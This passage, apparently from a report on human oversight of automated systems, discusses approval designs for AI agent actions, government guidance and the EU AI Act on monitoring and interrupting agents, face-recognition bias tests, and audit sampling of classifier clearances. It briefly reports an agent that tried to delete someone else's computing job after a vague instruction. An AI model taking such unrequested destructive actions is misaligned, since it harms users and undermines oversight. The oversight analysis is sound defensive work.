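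This is probably the best of the four for actions that allow it. It needs storage, and it can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data promptly. The agent must also lack permission to purge the stored copy, or an attacker who controls the agent could delete both the original and the copy. For publications and payments, the delay has to come before the action takes effect, since a week's grace period doesn't help once a stranger has copied a published password.

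Requiring users to type the target's name helps prevent actions on the wrong target. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the computing job whose name looked like the closest match. If the user had needed to type the job's name, she might have noticed that it wasn't hers. This works best when users take the name from their own records. If the screen displays the name, they can copy it as mechanically as they would click a button, especially if they do so ten times a day.

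Hiding the AI verdict could restore some of the independence that Bono's analysts lost when they saw false labels. The verdict on an agent's action is harder to hide, because a request to run a command already implies that the command is right. The reviewer can at least see the command and what it would affect before the agent's reasons. Asking her "Which records will this delete?" would also reveal more about her understanding than asking whether she approves.

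IMDA also suggests requiring a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. Requiring it for both is important because, if only rejection needed an explanation, approval would be easier, as it is with Elastic's button for closing cases. However, people can write justifications without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators could log numbers without noticing them.

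### Government guidance on AI agents

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI agents (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends live monitoring with the ability to interrupt an agent, mandatory human approval for decision-making steps, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. The agencies also want to prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

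The agencies call for human approval of actions where mistakes would be very damaging, such as system resets, data leaving the network and deletion of critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

The agencies suggest that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The person would then review an action that several agents had already endorsed, possibly because the same bad source misled them all. An organisation that follows this advice should probably show the reviewer the agents' votes only after she has decided.

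The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) repeated parts of the advice for particular audiences. In July, ASD (2026) recommended human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions by agents used in cyber defence. In August, in a notice about an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) told individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review and approve their actions.

In its framework, Singapore's IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments. It also recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, because reviewers can struggle to make sense of long logs.

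IMDA also tells organisations to check whether approvals still work by tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond. A low override rate is as ambiguous as the high approval rate in Claude Code. Very short response times are more informative, because nobody can evaluate a page of database commands in two seconds. Longer times are less so, since someone who takes two minutes may just have been away from her desk.

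IMDA advises blocking an action by default if no approver is available. That is right for deleting records or paying an invoice, which can usually wait until morning. But it could be disastrous if an agent needs approval to disconnect an infected computer at 3 a.m. while an attacker is copying files from it. Waiting is the irreversible choice in that case, because the organisation can easily reconnect the computer but can't take back the copied files. Organisations should set the default for each type of action before an emergency, by comparing the harm from wrongly blocking it with the harm from wrongly allowing it.

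### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on their output (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 14*). The article also requires that overseers be able to override or stop the system.

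Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule would probably apply to a shop in the EU that used a watchlist like Rite Aid's. It would not apply to a gate that only checks a visitor's face against their badge, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity differently from identifying an unknown person.

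The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm. The requirement is also fairly easy to meet elsewhere, because the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

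Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted one impostor in four when the photographs were labelled "same person". Two people with that error rate would both accept about 6% of impostors if their errors were independent, and probably more if they saw the same photographs and label.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association. The duties will cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which will usually exclude tools that sort phishing reports or review code.

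The main legal criticism is that knowing about a bias does not remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to include a notice. They note that the explicit duty falls on providers, while the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and working conditions. The Act requires that organisation to assign competent and trained people to oversight, but this requirement does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly interpret it to include automation bias.

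The experiments by Skitka and Bono indirectly support their doubt, since participants followed many wrong verdicts even though they knew the automation could err. However, the researchers told participants about the machine's errors, not about people's tendency to over-rely on machines, so neither experiment tested the awareness that the Act requires. A warning could also lead people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act mentions only over-reliance, which may encourage providers to design systems that make users too sceptical.

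The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrong approval rarely shows that the reviewer deferred to the system, since she might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. People may not even agree on the correct decision when it requires a judgment about fairness.

They argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so providers should have to check that their measures work. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and say that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be ideal but would be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar range, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.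 An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a manual mentions automation bias and that the screen has a stop button, but someone has to test the reviewer on a case the system gets wrong to learn whether she would press the button.

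## Bias testing and audits of what the classifier clears

To learn what a classifier misses, an organisation has to read some of the alerts, emails and reports that the classifier clears without human review, or test the classifier on items whose correct classification the organisation already knows. Asking people to confirm irreversible actions does little to catch these misses.

Bias testing here means comparing a classifier's error rates across kinds of item and groups of people. Differences by skin tone, sex and age matter most when software recognises faces. A phishing filter can also do badly on one attack technique, a code reviewer on one programming language, and an alert classifier on one log source. A tool that triages vulnerability reports may reject valid ones from first-time reporters. A detector of unusual logins may keep locking out staff who work in one region or who work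 nights.

A bias test has to compare the classifier's error rates across groups, not how often it flags each group. If attackers steal more passwords from staff who travel, a good classifier will flag those staff more often. The tester needs to know what share of each group's harmless logins the classifier flags and what share of the malicious ones it clears.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a team tests its phishing classifier on 1,000 malicious emails:

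| Attack type | Emails | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages | 600 | 590 | 98% |
| Malicious attachments | 350 | 340 | 97% |
| Changed bank details | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The team can discover the 40% recall only if someone recorded the type of each attack. It also needs enough examples to estimate recall precisely. With 50 emails of the third type, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. If the classifier had caught two of only five, the range would be 5% to 85%, which is nearly useless. The team therefore needs to deliberately collect examples of rare types.

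A team that tests a classifier for bias across 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one apparent difference by chance, even if no real differences exist. It should therefore retest any surprising result on new data.

### Face recognition

Face recognition is the best-measured case. British police use software from the company Cognitec to search for unknown suspects among the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested that software and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers searched about 180,000 photographs for 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets. The photographs included the person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

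The software returns a candidate only if the similarity score passes a threshold:

| Group | False matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 91.9% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 97.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 92.1% |
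| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate for Black people was 5.5%, but nearly all of those errors involved women, which a comparison by ethnicity alone would not show. Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then failed to find 13% of the Black people in the database, compared with 2% of the Asian people. A missed match does not harm a suspect in a police search, but the same error at an office door would lock out an employee.

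False matches harm the person in the database whom the software wrongly returns, usually someone of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the search image. The harm to each group therefore also depends on how often police search for people in that group. At a threshold of 0.7, if searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would be the subjects of about 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates.

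These rates are uncertain. The test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate for them, measured at 9.9%, could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The photographs were also much better than most security camera footage, and the test did not include the officers who check the candidates.

The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, among other criteria. This is a weak standard, because a smaller test finds fewer significant differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the difference was not statistically significant in this test. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office says its new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias", but the size of the remaining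 gaps matters as much as their statistical significance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares many developers' algorithms on far more photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports results with each algorithm's threshold set so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database produced a false match. In one example, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. Some of that gap arose because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate would still be about 60 times as high. Another algorithm's rate for every group was no more than three times its rate for East European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

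Gates that compare a visitor with one badge photograph have similar problems. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST researcher, gives results for a 2023 algorithm whose threshold was meant to allow one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. The algorithm wrongly matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. A company that relied on the one-in-33,000 figure would underestimate the false match rate for the Nigerian women by a factor of about 460.

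Poor lighting can make software miss a true match, but better cameras would not remove the differences in false matches between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these differences appear even in good photographs, possibly because the training data held too few examples of some groups. NIST advises choosing the threshold for whichever group has the most false matches. This makes the software miss some true matches in every group, and the threshold has to be chosen again for each algorithm.

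In its assessment of its live face recognition cameras, Essex Police planned a threshold of "0.6 or above". Campaigners pointed out that this figure came from a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In a later laboratory test, the system the force actually used identified 89% of the people on a watchlist. In a trial with paid actors at the force's own threshold, it identified 50.7%, so laboratory rates can be a poor guide to how a system performs on the street.

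### What police did with the results

Home Office tests in 2022 had already found bias in the national database, with more false positives for women, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs eventually raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed this a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to Briefly's summary under the same title.

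That drop is hard to interpret. In the laboratory test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven true matches in 100. Police may have lost mostly false leads, or true matches from blurred footage may score much lower than true matches from good photographs. Someone would have to follow up a random sample of the lost leads to find out.

In a statement quoted by the web magazine DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal by saying that the police had reissued training and guidance so that staff used existing safeguards. This makes human reviewers responsible for correcting the software's bias. But police inspectors later found that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting on them, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly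 two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true share could be quite different.

Bias tests are of little use if the results don't reach the people who could act on them. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not learn of the bias until late 2025, although it was in regular contact with the Home Office. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

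### Security classifiers

There is much less evidence on security classifiers. Some studies described earlier amount to bias tests, including those of detectors facing unfamiliar attacks and Shahriar and colleagues' test of how a stated author affects code review. But they compare attacks or invented authors, and do not measure how often a login detector locks out real staff in Lagos compared with London, or whether an access review tool more often recommends removing part-time workers' permissions.

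An organisation that buys such a tool should therefore probably run its own comparison. It can start with attributes it already records, such as log source, country, department and length of service. Complaints and investigated alarms will reveal false positives, but to count false negatives, the organisation has to audit what the classifier cleared.

### How many cleared items to read

An audit sample is a random selection of cleared items that people review to estimate what the classifier misses. In the running example, the classifier clears 933 alerts a day, two of them attacks. The chance of finding at least one attack in n random reviews is:

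1 − (1 − 2/933)ⁿ

A random sample of about 1,400 cleared alerts has a 95% chance of including at least one attack. The sample size needed is roughly three divided by the share of attacks among cleared alerts. The team could spread the reviews over a month, in which the classifier clears about 28,000 alerts. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 117 hours.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every attack they read. If they recognise 80%, the team needs about 1,750 reviews.

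Even a sample of this size gives only a rough estimate of recall. The auditors would find three missed attacks on average, and finding three is compatible with recall anywhere from about 75% to 98%. If they found none, the team could be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than about two attacks a day, which puts recall at 90% or better. To support a claim of 99% recall, they would have to read about 15,400 alerts and find no missed attacks, so a vendor's clean audit of 500 alerts is very weak evidence of high recall.

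### Sampling where misses are likelier

Stratified sampling divides the cleared alerts into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. Suppose the classifier clears 100 alerts a day with low confidence, and one of the two attacks is among them. A 95% chance of seeing an attack then takes about 300 random reviews within that group, compared with 1,400 across all cleared alerts.

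Targeted sampling needs fewer reviews because it concentrates on alerts where the team already expects errors. If all 300 reviews go to alerts the classifier is uncertain about, auditors cannot find an attack that it clears with high confidence. Strata based on known attack techniques leave a similar gap, because nobody can create a stratum for a technique that nobody has recognised. Alerts from such a technique end up in whichever stratum they resemble, possibly one that the team hardly samples because it seems safe.

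A team can guard against missed attacks by reserving some reviews for a random sample of the alerts it would not otherwise check. Suppose it reviews an extra 400 alerts over a month, drawn at random from the 833 that the classifier confidently clears each day. If a new technique adds ten attacks a day to that group, the auditors have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. With only the original one attack a day, the chance is about 38%.

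The team also has to weight the results by the size of each stratum. If auditors found three attacks in the 300 uncertain alerts and none in the other 400, the best estimate would be one missed attack a day. But finding none in 400 is still consistent with about six more a day among the confident clearances.

### Hiding the verdict from auditors

Auditors should judge each alert before they see the classifier's verdict. Otherwise they are likely to accept the errors they are supposed to count, which makes the classifier look better than it is. In Bono's trial, the catch rate was 83% without labels and 54% with a false "benign" label. At those rates, the chance that 1,400 reviews find no errors rises from 8% without labels to 20% with them.

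The team should mix alerts that the classifier flagged into the audit sample, without saying which are which. If auditors know that the classifier cleared every alert they review, they can infer the label even when it has been removed from the screen.

Blind auditors will also raise more false alarms, as Bono's control group did. Even if they wrongly suspected only 5% of the 1,400 alerts, they would flag about 70 harmless ones along with the three attacks. Someone has to investigate each flagged alert properly before the team counts it as a missed attack, and that can take longer than the first reading.

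### Planted test items

Random samples contain few attacks, and nobody knows in advance which alerts are attacks. Planted test items, by contrast, have known answers. Airports routinely insert fake threats into the X-ray images that screeners examine.

A planted item tests different parts of the process depending on where it enters. A fake bomb added to the image on a screener's monitor tests only the screener, because the detection system never scanned a real object. A dummy bomb in a real suitcase tests the machine and the screener together. In email triage, sending a harmless imitation of an attack through the whole system tests both the classifier and any review that follows. Running it through the classifier alone tests only the classifier, and giving an analyst an email with a false label, as Bono did, tests only the analyst. A team that reports a "detection rate" should say which of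 these it measured.

Planted items can also help people stay alert. Adding 20 of them to a day's 933 cleared alerts raises the share of items worth finding from about 0.2% to 2.3%, which is close to the rate at airport checkpoints. Threats were far more common in Huegli and colleagues' experiment, so its results do not show that 2.3% is enough to keep people alert.

The main weakness of planted attacks is that people can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the imitations. Planted attacks therefore cannot replace a random sample, but they can make the estimate from one more accurate. If auditors catch 16 of 20 planted attacks, the team can divide the number of real attacks the auditors found by 0.8 to estimate how many the sample contained, provided the planted ones were about as hard to spot. The team also has to remove the imitations from its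 training data and count of real incidents.

### What a bad result should change

The British police reversal suggests that an organisation should decide how to respond to a bad result before it gets one, because people may depend on the system by the time the result arrives. The break-even rule for review can provide a threshold. With the earlier figures of $5 per review, an 80% catch rate and a $4,000 loss per missed attack, review pays for itself once more than one in 640 cleared alerts is an attack. A team can apply the rule to each type of alert separately and restore review only where it pays for itself. Because audit estimates are so uncertain, a cautious team would act when the upper end of the plausible range for the attack rate exceeds the threshold.

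An outside body may enforce such a decision more reliably than the organisation that benefits from the system. The UK government plans to require police to show independent evidence that face recognition does not discriminate, and to create a regulator that could pause its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

When analysts discover a missed attack, they also have reason to recheck alerts the classifier cleared earlier. If it has wrongly cleared two attacks a day and the team keeps logs for 90 days, about 180 missed attacks may be in the archive. Reading all 84,000 cleared alerts would be impractical, but analysts can search for those that share a sender, command or login pattern with the attack they found. This works well for systematic errors but poorly for scattered ones, which have little in common.

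The team should then correct any wrong labels it finds before anyone retrains the classifier. Labels from a random audit sample are also useful for retraining, but bias-test items should stay out of the training data, or the next test will measure how well the classifier has memorized them.

### Appeals

Audits of cleared items do not help an employee the classifier has wrongly locked out. She needs to know that software was involved, what it decided and how to reach a person who can change the decision. That person should look for new information, for example by calling her manager, and not just reread the file. If restoring her access temporarily would do little harm, the organisation can do so while it decides.

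Appeals also reveal errors, but only those that people notice and have time to contest. Few appeals from contractors might mean that there were few mistakes or that nobody told contractors they could appeal. An organisation learns from an appeal only if someone looks for the cause of the error. Rite Aid's staff repeatedly rejected the same bad match, but the photograph behind it stayed in the system.

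British police may have missed such a chance in the case of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian descent. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that officers arrested him in January 2026 for a burglary 100 miles from his home and held him for about ten hours. Face recognition had matched him with footage of someone he said looked about ten years younger. He says the police admitted that bias in the software may have led to the arrest, but an officer told him the issue would not be raised for "wider organisational learning" because it was already under strategic review. The force apologised for his distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful. It says the software provided intelligence and did not determine the arrest.

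### Whether audits bring the workload back

Audits restore some of the work that organisations save by automating triage, so organisations may object to them. For the team in the example, reading a month's sample would take about 117 hours, or about 5% of the 2,330 hours needed to read every cleared alert. Investigating suspicions would take additional time.

The objection is much stronger for a small organisation, because the number of reviews needed depends on how rare the misses are and hardly at all on how many alerts are cleared. A team that clears 93 alerts a day, with the same share of attacks, still needs about 1,400 reviews, which is half of everything it clears in a month. It could spread the reviews over six months, but a new blind spot might then go unnoticed for most of that time. Several small organisations that use the same classifier could pool their samples, since they probably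 share its systematic errors. However, differences in their alerts would make the combined estimate less accurate for each organisation.

A better classifier also needs a larger audit, because its misses are rarer. If recall improved until only one cleared alert in 9,330 was an attack, the team would need about 28,000 reviews for the same 95% chance of seeing one. The team would then probably use its time better on planted items and targeted samples, while keeping a small random sample for attacks nobody has thought of.
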